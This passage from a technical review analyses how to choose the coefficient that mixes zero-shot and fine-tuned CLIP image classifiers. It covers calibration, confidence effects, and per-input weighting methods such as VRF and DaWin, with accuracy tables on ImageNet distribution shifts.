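Dividing by 1 − α + αλ doesn't change which score is highest, and it gives an ordinary mixture of f₀ and f₁ in which the fine-tuned model's share is

β = αλ/(1 − α + αλ).

With λ = 2, a nominal α of 0.5 acts like 0.67, and a true half-and-half mixture needs α = 1/3. If accuracy peaks at a true share of β\*, the peak coefficient is

α\* = β\*/(β\* + λ(1 − β\*)).

The next table applies this to two peaks that are at 0.70 and 0.40 when λ = 1, as they are for ViT-B/16.

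| λ | In-distribution peak | Shifted-data peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

If λ is the same for both distributions, changing it moves both peaks in the same direction and can't change their order. If the peaks coincide for one shared value of λ, they coincide for all. Confidence can therefore separate the peaks only if λ differs between the two distributions.

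The difference would have to be large. The formula amounts to multiplying the odds α/(1 − α) by λ. If both distributions had the same β\*, λ would have to be 3.5 times as large under shift for the peaks to fall at 0.70 on ImageNet and 0.40 under shift. For the linear classifier on the same model, with peaks at 0.90 and 0.35, it would have to be about 17 times as large.

These formulas are exact for output-space ensembles and for linear classifiers, but when the weights of whole networks are mixed, the scale of every layer matters. Lin and colleagues analysed this in their feature model by multiplying both layers of one network by a constant. In their example, a constant just above √5 makes the scores about five times as large and lowers the equal average's shifted accuracy by more than 3.4 points when p = 0.9. A smaller α would reverse this loss. Because the two networks in the example share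 no features, the balance returns at α = 1/(1 + √5), or 0.31, when mixing weights and at α = 1/6 when mixing outputs.

### Which model is more confident?

Wortsman and colleagues measured the difference between a model's highest and second-highest scores, averaged over a test set, for zero-shot CLIP and the fine-tuned linear classifier. The difference was larger for the fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet and for the zero-shot model on shifted data.

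They also looked at images on which the two models give different answers. One model overrides the other if the mixture at α = 0.5 gives that model's answer. On ImageNet, the linear classifier overrode the zero-shot model more often than the reverse. On the shifted sets, the reverse was true, except on ImageNetV2. The mixture therefore favours the model that is better on the given data, even with α fixed.

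This is the wrong direction for an explanation of the early peak. Here λ is smaller on shifted data than on ImageNet, and a smaller λ moves a peak towards the fine-tuned model. If one rescaled the scores so that the two models were equally confident on each distribution, the shifted-data peak would move closer to the zero-shot model and the ImageNet peak closer to the fine-tuned one. For these classifiers, differences in confidence seem to narrow the distance between the peaks. (The argument treats the average difference between the top two scores as a measure of λ, which is rough. Only images on which the answer changes along the path affect the peak, and they may not be typical.)

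Lin and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion for end-to-end fine-tuning. They found that the zero-shot ViT-B/16 was well calibrated and the fine-tuned one was badly overconfident, especially under shift. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 0.37 and its average confidence was above 0.7. After calibration on ImageNet, its confidence on ImageNet-A was still above 0.6.

The two teams studied different models and asked different questions. Wortsman and colleagues asked which model is more confident, whereas Lin and colleagues asked whether a model is more confident than its accuracy justifies. Measurements by Kumar and colleagues help connect these questions because they include both confidence and accuracy for a zero-shot and a fine-tuned ViT-B/16. Kumar and colleagues calibrated each model on ImageNet before taking the measurements. The figures are percentages.

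| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy | Zero-shot confidence | Fine-tuned accuracy | Fine-tuned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4 | 68.1 | 81.7 | 82.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 75.5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 53.2 | 40.5 | 50.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.5 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 57.8 |

Both descriptions fit this table. As with the linear classifiers, the fine-tuned model is more confident than the zero-shot model on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 and less confident on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R. But its confidence also exceeds its accuracy on all three shifted sets, by 10.1 points on ImageNet Sketch. Confidence moves in the right direction under shift, but not far enough. On ImageNet-R, the zero-shot model leads by 25.1 points in accuracy but only 16.2 in confidence.

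The ImageNet-A results are harder to reconcile. If the zero-shot model is well calibrated there, its confidence should be close to its accuracy, at about 50%, so the fine-tuned model is more confident despite being less accurate. Wortsman and colleagues' linear classifiers showed no such reversal on average across the shifted sets. Fine-tuning the encoder may explain the difference, since it lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A much more than fine-tuning the classifier alone. However, the models also differed in size, and a difference between scores is not directly comparable with a probability.

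### How overconfidence can still matter

As explained in the previous section, if two calibrated models make independent errors and the classes are equally common, adding their scores with equal weights is best on any distribution. Suppose instead that the zero-shot model's scores are k₀ times their calibrated size and the fine-tuned model's are k₁ times theirs. Equal weights on the calibrated scores then require

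α = k₀/(k₀ + k₁).

If both models are calibrated on ImageNet but the fine-tuned model's scores are twice as large as they should be under shift, accuracy peaks at 0.5 on ImageNet and at 0.33 on the shifted data. Overconfidence can therefore contribute to an early peak on shifted data even when the fine-tuned model is less confident than the zero-shot model. Good calibration would bring the two peaks together, but the fine-tuned model's overconfidence under shift keeps them some distance apart.

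This benchmark cannot explain ImageNet's late peak, though. A peak at 0.70 would require the zero-shot model's scores to be inflated 2.3 times as much as the fine-tuned model's, but Lin and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was the overconfident one on ImageNet too. The two models' errors are probably not independent, and mixing weights is not exactly the same as mixing scores.

Lin and colleagues also computed margins from probabilities for the lost images and found that, on average, the fine-tuned model was wrong by a larger margin than the zero-shot model was right. If margins computed from scores followed the same pattern, such an image would usually switch before α = 0.5. This may be why the equal average does worse than the zero-shot model on the disputed images of ImageNet-R.

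### Fine-tuning with less confidence

If overconfidence gives the fine-tuned model too much influence, preventing that overconfidence during training should improve the mixture. Lin and colleagues tried this with BANG (balanced averaging), which fine-tunes with label smoothing, Mixup or both, and then averages the result with the zero-shot model as usual.

Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes, so increasing the scores eventually stops lowering the loss. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion. The next table shows the results for ViT-B/16. The last two columns are new estimates of the peaks, calculated from Lin and colleagues' accuracies using the formula with the endpoint gap and the midpoint gain.

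| Fine-tuning | ImageNet: fine-tuned | ImageNet: α = 0.5 | Shifted average: fine-tuned | Shifted average: α = 0.5 | Estimated ImageNet peak | Estimated shifted peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.3 | 81.7 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Label smoothing | 82.0 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 63.9 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Mixup | 83.0 | 81.5 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Both | 82.9 | 81.6 | 56.6 | 64.9 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

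Using both methods raises the shifted average at α = 0.5 by 1.9 points, to 64.9%. Part of that gain requires no new training, since the ordinary path reaches 63.5% at α = 0.40. But no α on that path reaches 64.9%, so BANG also raises the curve.

BANG also seems to move both peaks towards the fine-tuned model by about 0.06 each, leaving them roughly 0.3 apart. We would expect this if BANG mainly lowered λ on both distributions or produced a better fine-tuned model. Errors in the formula can be as large as these movements, so the estimates are too imprecise to detect small changes, but they do make it unlikely that BANG removes most of the distance between the peaks.

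Much of the improvement comes from the fine-tuned model itself. With both methods, its accuracy on shifted data rises by 2.8 points, which raises the average of the two endpoints by 1.4. The midpoint gain rises by only 0.5 points. ImageNet-A accounts for about three fifths of the total improvement, as its accuracy at α = 0.5 rises from 52.2% to 58.2%. Its estimated peak also moves the furthest, from 0.32 to 0.43, mostly because the fine-tuned model's accuracy there rises from 36.7% to 43.6%.

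Label smoothing alone is a better test of confidence because it hardly changes the fine-tuned model's shifted accuracy. At the weakest setting, which takes 0.05 from the correct label, the fine-tuned model scores 53.6% under shift, slightly less than after ordinary fine-tuning. Yet the mixture at α = 0.5 scores 63.6%, compared with 63.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. A natural explanation is that smoothing makes the fine-tuned model less confident. The gain is also about as large as the one from lowering α to 0.40 on the ordinary path, as the hidden-weight account implies.

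Another result supports that account. With BANG, the lost images that the equal average still gets right rise from 10.6% to 13.4% of the shifted data. This 2.8-point increase is larger than the increase in total accuracy, so the average must have become less accurate on the other images. A smaller effective share for the fine-tuned model would have this effect, because the average would keep more of the zero-shot model's right answers and lose some of the fine-tuned model's.

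Lin and colleagues also tried flipping, rotating and recolouring the training images. None of these reduced overconfidence, and the mixtures scored 63.1%, 63.1% and 63.4% on shifted data. But Mixup also produced a much more accurate fine-tuned model than any of the three, so this comparison can't isolate the role of confidence in Mixup's success.

### Rescaling without retraining

To separate the effect of calibration from that of better fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues also rescaled the ordinary fine-tuned model. According to their main text, dividing its weights by suitable constants nearly matches BANG. But the appendix reports an average accuracy of 64.1% on shifted data, which is only 1.1 points of BANG's 1.9-point gain.

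Lin and colleagues in effect chose α separately for each shifted set, by picking the best of four networks on the ordinary path, with α = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Dividing the fine-tuned weights by c and averaging them equally with the zero-shot weights gives, up to an overall factor, the mixture with α = 1/(1 + c), so these choices correspond to dividing by 4, 2.3, 1.5 and 1. The same selection from the sweep published by Wortsman and colleagues gives 63.9%, close to Lin and colleagues' result.

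Rescaling in this way selects a better point on the same curve, without moving the peaks or raising the curve. Finding that point requires labelled images from each shifted set. The gain doesn't show that overconfidence is why α = 0.5 is too high for several shifted sets.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the encoder at the midpoint and changed only the fine-tuned classifier's share of the final layer. They again chose the best share for each shifted set, but average accuracy stayed at 63.0%. If the early peak came mainly from oversized scores at the output, accuracy should have risen. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to features inside the network that are also out of balance, so adjusting the last layer is not enough. The result fits equally well with the possibility that the encoder learned features that work less well on shifted images, whatever their scale.

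### Calibrating before mixing

Kumar and colleagues instead corrected confidence at the output. They divided each model's scores by a constant, called a temperature, chosen so that the model's average confidence on in-distribution validation images equals its accuracy. They then averaged the two models' probabilities with equal weights. For comparison, they tried averages without this calibration, and averages whose weights they tuned for the highest in-distribution accuracy.

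On fourteen datasets, the calibrated ensembles had an average shifted accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 73.1% for equal weights without calibration and 72.1% for tuned weights. In-distribution, the calibrated and tuned ensembles were about equally accurate. The robust model on its own scored 74.6% under shift, so calibration mainly kept its shifted accuracy while raising in-distribution accuracy from 86.9% to 90.0%. (These averages include the three shifts with misleading cues.)

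If one adds scores instead of probabilities, calibration is just another way to choose α. Let T₀ and T₁ be the temperatures of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Then f₀/T₀ + f₁/T₁ has the same top class as a mixture with

α = T₀/(T₀ + T₁).

Both temperatures come from in-distribution data and stay fixed, so they act as a constant λ and cannot make the separate peaks coincide. Tuning selects the α where in-distribution accuracy peaks. Calibration has an advantage over tuned weights because it sets α without searching for a peak and arrives at a different value.

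The results for CLIP show how much this can matter. In the first two rows below, both models have equal weight, and the third row uses the weights that were best on ImageNet. None of the three uses calibration.

| Combination | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, equal weights | 82.1 | 73.7 | 52.1 | 73.1 |
| Probabilities, equal weights | 82.1 | 73.4 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
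| Scores, tuned weights | 82.7 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 64.7 |

Tuning raises accuracy by 0.6 points on ImageNet, barely changes it on ImageNetV2, and lowers it by 8.4 points on ImageNet-R. Averaging probabilities instead of scores adds 4.4 points on ImageNet-R, probably because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much one overconfident model can affect the average.

Landcover provides a case in which confidence barely responds to the shift. The task is to identify types of land from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and shifted data from Africa. The standard model also uses climate data, which the robust model leaves out. Kumar and colleagues calibrated both on data from outside Africa and obtained these figures:

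| Model | In-distribution accuracy | In-distribution confidence | Shifted accuracy | Shifted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 76.5 | 55.7 | 72.0 |
| Robust | 72.7 | 71.3 | 60.4 | 66.0 |

The standard model is about five points more confident than the other model in-distribution and six points more confident under shift, even though it is the less accurate of the two under shift. Because this difference in confidence hardly changes, it can explain little of the distance between the in-distribution and shifted accuracy peaks. The best weights for the two conditions still appear to differ, since weights tuned in-distribution gave a shifted accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 60.5% for equal weights on the uncalibrated scores, though results varied by about a point between runs.

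The calibrated ensemble scored 60.8%, slightly more than the robust model, even though the standard model was less accurate and, on average, more confident. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to how the ensemble combines the models on individual inputs. The standard model can be too confident overall and still be less confident than the robust model on many of the inputs that only the robust model gets right.

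## Choosing the coefficient, and choosing it separately for each input

Anyone who deploys a mixed model has to choose α, usually with labelled images from the fine-tuning distribution but none from the data the model will later be used on. Choosing the α that gives the highest accuracy on held-out images from the fine-tuning distribution finds the in-distribution peak, which is too close to the fine-tuned model for most shifted data.

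Zhu and colleagues chose α this way for the ensembles they used as baselines. On the weight-space path of ViT-B/16, they chose 0.7, which gives 82.5% on ImageNet and 60.6% on the shifted average. An α of 0.5 gives 81.7% and 63.0%, so tuning on ImageNet gains 0.8 points there and loses 2.4 under shift. *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same procedure for the smaller ViT-B/32, which gave an α of 0.8 and a shifted average of 51.0%. Choosing a separate α for each shifted set, using that set's labels, gave an average of 55.0%.

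*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) still selects α from 0.1 to 0.9 by in-distribution validation accuracy. With α chosen this way, mixing raises its fine-tuned model's average accuracy on shifted data only from 63.2% to 63.5%. A smaller α might raise it more.

Since the in-distribution curve is flat near its peak, one could instead take the smallest α whose validation accuracy is within half a point of the best. In the sweeps described earlier, this would select about 0.55 for ViT-B/16, where average shifted accuracy peaks at 0.40; 0.45 for ViT-L/14@336, where it peaks at 0.35; and 0.20 for BASIC-L, where it peaks at 0.10 to 0.20. This suggestion is based on only three sweeps and would need testing on others.

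### A fixed value of 0.5

Wortsman and colleagues, who recommend α = 0.5 as a default, leave the search for the best α on a given target to future work. For ViT-L/14@336, they compared the default with the best α for each row of the following table:

| Test data | End-to-end, α = 0.5 | End-to-end, best α | Linear classifier, α = 0.5 | Linear classifier, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.8 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
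| ImageNetV2 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 64.7 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| ObjectNet | 71.1 | 72.1 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 79.9 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.4 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| Shifted average | 76.9 | 77.4 | 75.9 | 75.9 |

After end-to-end fine-tuning, a fixed coefficient of 0.5 is never more than 1.1 points below the best. For the linear classifier, it matches the best average accuracy on shifted data but falls 1.6 points short on ImageNet, where accuracy peaks at 0.80 or later. A fixed 0.5 is a good compromise for these models because it happens to lie between their two peaks. It is less dependable when the zero-shot model is very poor. On iWildCam's wildlife photographs, it beat the fine-tuned model for Wortsman and colleagues but not for Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, whose zero-shot model was weaker.

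### Choosing α on the evaluation benchmarks

Xue and Xu chose α for their fashion search model on the same benchmarks they used to evaluate it. They picked 0.4, which gave the largest minimum lead over the baselines across all benchmarks. They argue that there is little room for overfitting because the two ends of the path are fixed and α is a single number. They add that every value from 0.3 to 0.6 beats all the baselines.

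This is a reasonable answer to the worry about chance, since picking among ten closely related networks can't inflate recall by much. Even a little inflation could matter on Fashion200k, though, where their model leads the strongest baseline by 0.286 to 0.283. A more serious problem is that Fashion200k stands in for an unfamiliar catalogue, yet they used its relevance judgements to set α. The result therefore shows how well the best mixture can do on Fashion200k, but not how well a mixture would do on a new catalogue that has no judgements yet.

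Xue and Xu describe choosing α on the evaluation benchmarks as standard practice for WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues do report the best α for each test set, but they also report the results for α = 0.5 alongside it.

If some labelled target images exist, one can choose α on a few of them and test on the rest. ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-A falls by 7.2 points between α = 0.30 and α = 0.70. If 15% of the images change between right and wrong over that range, about 120 labelled images are enough for the difference to equal two standard errors.

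### Two kinds of image

All of these compromises arise because a single α has to serve every image. Suppose that images come in two kinds, one on which accuracy peaks near the fine-tuned model and another on which it peaks near the zero-shot model. If a share q of a test set is of the first kind, accuracy on the whole set is

A(α) = q·A_F(α) + (1 − q)·A_Z(α),

where A_F and A_Z are the accuracies on the two kinds. ImageNet would peak late because its q is large, and a set of drawings would peak early because its q is small, even if each kind of image behaved in exactly the same way in both sets.

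A rule that could identify an input's kind from the image alone could use the best α for each kind. Its accuracy would be q·max A_F + (1 − q)·max A_Z, which is never below the maximum of A(α). This gives a way to test whether the peaks differ because the test sets contain the two kinds in different proportions. If so, one good rule should match or beat each test set's best constant α.

Measurements by Oh and colleagues suggest how much the best α varies from image to image. For ViT-B/32, they tried values from 0.05 to 0.95 on each image and recorded the one that gave the lowest loss. They published the standard deviation of these values and their mean squared distance from 0.8. That squared distance equals the variance plus the square of the mean's distance from 0.8, so one can work out the means, which are new here:

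| Test set | Mean of the best α per image | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| ObjectNet | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The means fall in roughly the same order as the peaks for ViT-B/16, and the spread within each set is larger than any difference between the sets. The account requires both results. However, finding the best α for each image requires the correct labels. If two models guessed at random, the best α would also vary widely between images, but it could not be predicted from them. The test therefore depends on rules that choose α without labels.

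### VRF: distance to the zero-shot model's failures

Zhu and colleagues' variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF) gives the fine-tuned model more weight on images that resemble known failures of the zero-shot model. The variance formula discussed earlier justifies this weighting.

Before deployment, one runs both models on the training images and keeps those that only the fine-tuned model classifies correctly. The fine-tuned encoder's features for these images form the zero-shot failure set. For a new image, one computes the same features and the distance d to the k-th nearest member of the set, where k is 0.1% of the set's size. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the nearest limits the influence of mislabelled images. All features have length 1, so d lies between 0 and 2. The fine-tuned model's weight is

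ω = 1/(1 + exp((d − a)/b)),

and the final answer comes from averaging the two models' class probabilities with weights ω and 1 − ω. The constants a and b come from a search on ImageNet validation data.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model's weight in the average is 0.86 for the closest test images (at a distance of about 0.4) and still 0.45 for the farthest (at about 1.63). The closest images mostly show finely distinguished species, such as newts and butterflies, and the farthest are tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

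The next table compares VRF with ensembles whose α had the highest in-distribution validation accuracy. All the fine-tuning was end-to-end.

| Model and test data | Weight-space ensemble | Output-space ensemble | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 77.9 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| ViT-B/32, shifted average | 50.5 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82.5 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| ViT-B/16, shifted average | 60.6 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
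| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
| ViT-B/32, STL-10 (shifted) | 95.7 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| ViT-B/16, STL-10 (shifted) | 97.8 | 96.6 | 98.4 |

VRF is the most accurate of the three on all the shifted data. In-distribution, it is 0.1 to 0.4 points below the weight-space ensemble, and on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/32 it is also slightly below the output-space ensemble.

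However, the baselines use the α that maximizes in-distribution accuracy, so part of VRF's advantage comes from that poor choice. In the appendix, the weight-space ensemble of ViT-B/16 at α = 0.6 scores 82.4% on ImageNet and 61.9% on the shifted average, level with VRF. The ensemble runs one network, whereas VRF runs two and adds a neighbour search of about 2 milliseconds per image. For this model, there is little practical reason to use VRF instead of a well-chosen fixed α.

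As a test of the two-kinds account, VRF is more interesting. It averages outputs, so the fair comparison is with constant weights in an output-space ensemble. With a separate best constant for each, that ensemble reaches 82.2% on ImageNet and 61.8% on the shifted average. VRF reaches 82.3% and 61.8% with one rule. The comparison is harder set by set:

| Test set | Best constant α | Accuracy at that α | VRF | VRF with a and b tuned on the set |
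|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.5 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 0.3 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 57.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.3 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.2 | 51.2 | 48.4 | 51.4 |

VRF beats the best constant on three sets and falls short on the other three, by 2.8 points on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A images are ordinary photographs, so many of them probably lie close to ImageNet photographs in the failure set. The fine-tuned model still does badly on them, so distance would then be a misleading indicator of its accuracy.

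In the last column, a and b were chosen using the labels of each test set, and VRF beats the best constant on all six. So the best weight seems to vary between images within a single test set. But the average gain on the shifted sets is only about half a point, and VRF had two numbers to tune instead of one.

Replacing the failure set with the entire training set lowers average accuracy on shifted data from 61.8% to 61.0%, so nearness to images that fine-tuning helped is more informative than nearness to ImageNet in general. Replacing the smooth weight with a hard switch between the models gives 81.3% on ImageNet and 58.4% on shifted data. These match the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet and the zero-shot model's accuracy on shifted data, so a switch based on distance does little more than detect which dataset an image came from.

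### DaWin: the more certain model gets more weight

DaWin needs no stored images. It relies on the entropy of each model's class probabilities p_j,

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. With H0 for the zero-shot model and H1 for the fine-tuned model, the coefficient for an image x is

α(x) = exp(−H1)/(exp(−H0) + exp(−H1)).

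If H0 = 2 and H1 = 1, α(x) is 0.73. Oh and colleagues first calibrate both models on ImageNet validation images, then mix the weights with this coefficient. By default they also add a correction based on the entropies of the whole test set, which requires having all the unlabelled images in advance and knowing that they belong together.

Building a new network for every image would be slow, so DaWin sorts the coefficients into a few clusters by fitting a mixture of beta distributions, then builds one network per cluster. The ImageNet experiments used two to five clusters. On ViT-B/32, DaWin still takes three times the computation and memory of a single mixed network. Evaluation on the ImageNet test sets took DaWin 1,802 seconds, or 1,341 with the two original models running in parallel, compared with 1,040 for the single mixed network.

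The results below also include a simpler use of entropy, which gives each image the answer of whichever original model has the lower entropy.

| Model and test data | Constant α tuned on ImageNet | Lower-entropy model | DaWin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 79.1 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| ViT-B/32, shifted average | 51.0 | 52.9 | 54.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 83.5 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| ViT-B/16, shifted average | 64.2 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
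| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 87.3 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| ViT-L/14, shifted average | 73.2 | 74.7 | 76.0 |

DaWin loses 0.1 to 0.4 points on ImageNet and gains about 3 under shift. Oh and colleagues compare this with an oracle that computes α(x) from the probabilities the two models assign to the correct class. For ViT-B/32, the oracle scores 83.4% on ImageNet and 60.6% under shift. These scores are not a realistic upper limit, because the oracle gives more weight to whichever model assigns the correct class a higher probability, even when nothing in the image indicates which model that is.

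A control in their appendix changes how one should read DaWin's gain. They drew coefficients at random from a normal distribution, ignoring the images altogether:

| Coefficient for ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.8 | 79.1 | 51.0 |
| Random, mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.1 | 79.1 | 51.1 |
| Random, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.2 | 77.5 | 54.1 |
| Entropy, without the test-set correction | 78.3 | 54.1 |
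| Entropy, with the correction | 78.7 | 54.4 |

Random α values around 0.5 do as well under shift as the uncorrected entropy rule. So most of DaWin's gain over the tuned constant comes from using a smaller α on average, which doesn't require looking at the image. Looking at the image helps on ImageNet, where the entropy rule scores 0.8 points higher than the random values, or 1.2 with the correction. DaWin is 0.4 points below the tuned constant on ImageNet and, under shift, 0.6 below the 55.0% achieved by using labels to tune a separate α for each shifted set. One rule therefore comes close to both optima, as the two-kinds account predicts.

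The simpler method, picking one model's answer for each image, provides better evidence for the account because it involves no averaging and so can't give the right answer on images that both models get wrong. For ViT-B/32, using the better original model on each entire shifted set would average 50.7%. Picking by entropy gives 52.9%, so at least 2.1 points must come from choosing well between the models on images within the same set. Entropy adds little to a mixture near 0.5, probably because a constant mixture already favours the more confident model on each image, as the linear-classifier results of Wortsman and colleagues indicated.

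### What the rules leave open about the cause

Neither rule identifies the cues involved. A sketch may lie far from the failure set because it lacks the textures that the fine-tuned model learned to use, because fine-tuning distorted the features of unfamiliar images, or because it doesn't look like a photograph. Each of these would lower the weight in the same way. High entropy has many possible causes too. Entropy also depends on the model's confidence, and without calibration DaWin's ImageNet accuracy falls from 78.7% to 76.6%.

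DaWin weights the fine-tuned model most heavily on cluttered images, where the labelled object competes with several others, and VRF does so on images of closely related species. Both patterns fit the idea that fine-tuning teaches the model how ImageNet assigns its labels. They explain less about why fine-tuning hurts on other images. Showing that a particular cue matters would require testing whether the best α differs between paired images that differ only in that cue, such as a carton with and without a watermark.

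### Setting α from unlabelled target data

Between a single constant and a coefficient for every image, there is the option of adjusting α to the data that are currently arriving. AdaWiSE, which Döbler, Feil and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Fine-Tuning and Adaptation of Zero-Shot Models via Adaptive Weight-Space Ensembling*, searches at test time for the α that minimises the entropy of the mixed model's predictions. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from the values tried so far which value is worth trying next. (*AWE* addresses a related problem, setting the ensemble weight when there are too few labelled examples for a validation set.)

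An overconfident model has low entropy even when it is wrong, so low entropy doesn't guarantee high accuracy. But minimizing entropy doesn't necessarily select the fine-tuned model. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, Oh and colleagues found mixtures whose average entropy was lower than that of either original model. The method's usefulness depends on whether entropy is also lowest at the α where accuracy peaks, which this finding doesn't establish.

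Entropy has worked less well on medical images. In *T3*, Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed a general CLIP model with one fine-tuned for a type of medical image and tested on corrupted images and unfamiliar classes. Average accuracy on the shifted data was 38.1% for the general model, 55.0% for the fine-tuned one and only 44.5% for DaWin. They argue that entropy is misleading when both models are confident but disagree. DaWin gives two equally confident models equal weight, even if one of them is usually wrong.

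Their own method, T³, measures how much the two models' probabilities disagree, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence I, and sets α = 1/(1 + exp(−I)) with the usual settings. This divergence lies between 0 and 0.69 with natural logarithms, so α can only range from 0.50 to 0.67, before a small adjustment for very confident models. The divergence is also symmetrical, so it can't show which model is right. T³ scored 58.1% and a version with one α per batch scored 58.2%, so Imam and colleagues gained nothing from treating images separately. A constant α somewhat above 0.5 might do nearly as well. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) also proposes one coefficient per batch of unlabelled medical images, chosen from entropy without further training.

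### Different coefficients for different layers

Fine-tuning doesn't change all layers equally, so a single α moves some of them much further than others. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) compared the weights of a model that interprets images and text with those of a version fine-tuned to control robots. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that differ only in scale, fell from about 0.80–0.85 in the earliest layers to 0.65–0.70 in the deepest. With learned merging coefficients, the merged model was closer to the robot version in every layer. These results show why one might want a separate coefficient for each layer, although they measure weights rather than accuracy under shift.

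AdaMerging learns such coefficients by minimising entropy on unlabelled test images. Oh and colleagues compared it with DaWin on a different problem, combining eight versions of ViT-B/32 fine-tuned for eight tasks. A plain average of the weights scored 65.9%, AdaMerging 80.0% and DaWin 86.3%. AdaMerging produced one network for all eight tasks and DaWin built a separate one for each, so this doesn't show that adapting the coefficients to inputs is better than adapting them to layers.

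Another approach avoids choosing α at deployment by training a single network to take the mixture's place. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, continue fine-tuning from the fine-tuned weights θ1 and minimise

L(w) + λ‖w − θ0‖² + β·E[L(θ1 + t(w − θ1))],

where L is the fine-tuning loss and E averages over values of t between 0 and 1. The second term keeps the new weights w close to the zero-shot model, and the third keeps the loss low along the straight path from θ1 to w. This replaces the choice of α with a choice of λ and β.

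Wang and colleagues applied it to CoOp, a method that tunes CLIP's captions instead of its encoders. On eleven datasets, average accuracy on new classes rose from 63.2% to 74.0%, almost the zero-shot model's 74.2%, while accuracy on the training classes fell from 82.7% to 80.8%. They report that their single network beats the ensembles on the ImageNet shifts, with comparable in-distribution accuracy. Averaging this network with the zero-shot model still improved the results further.
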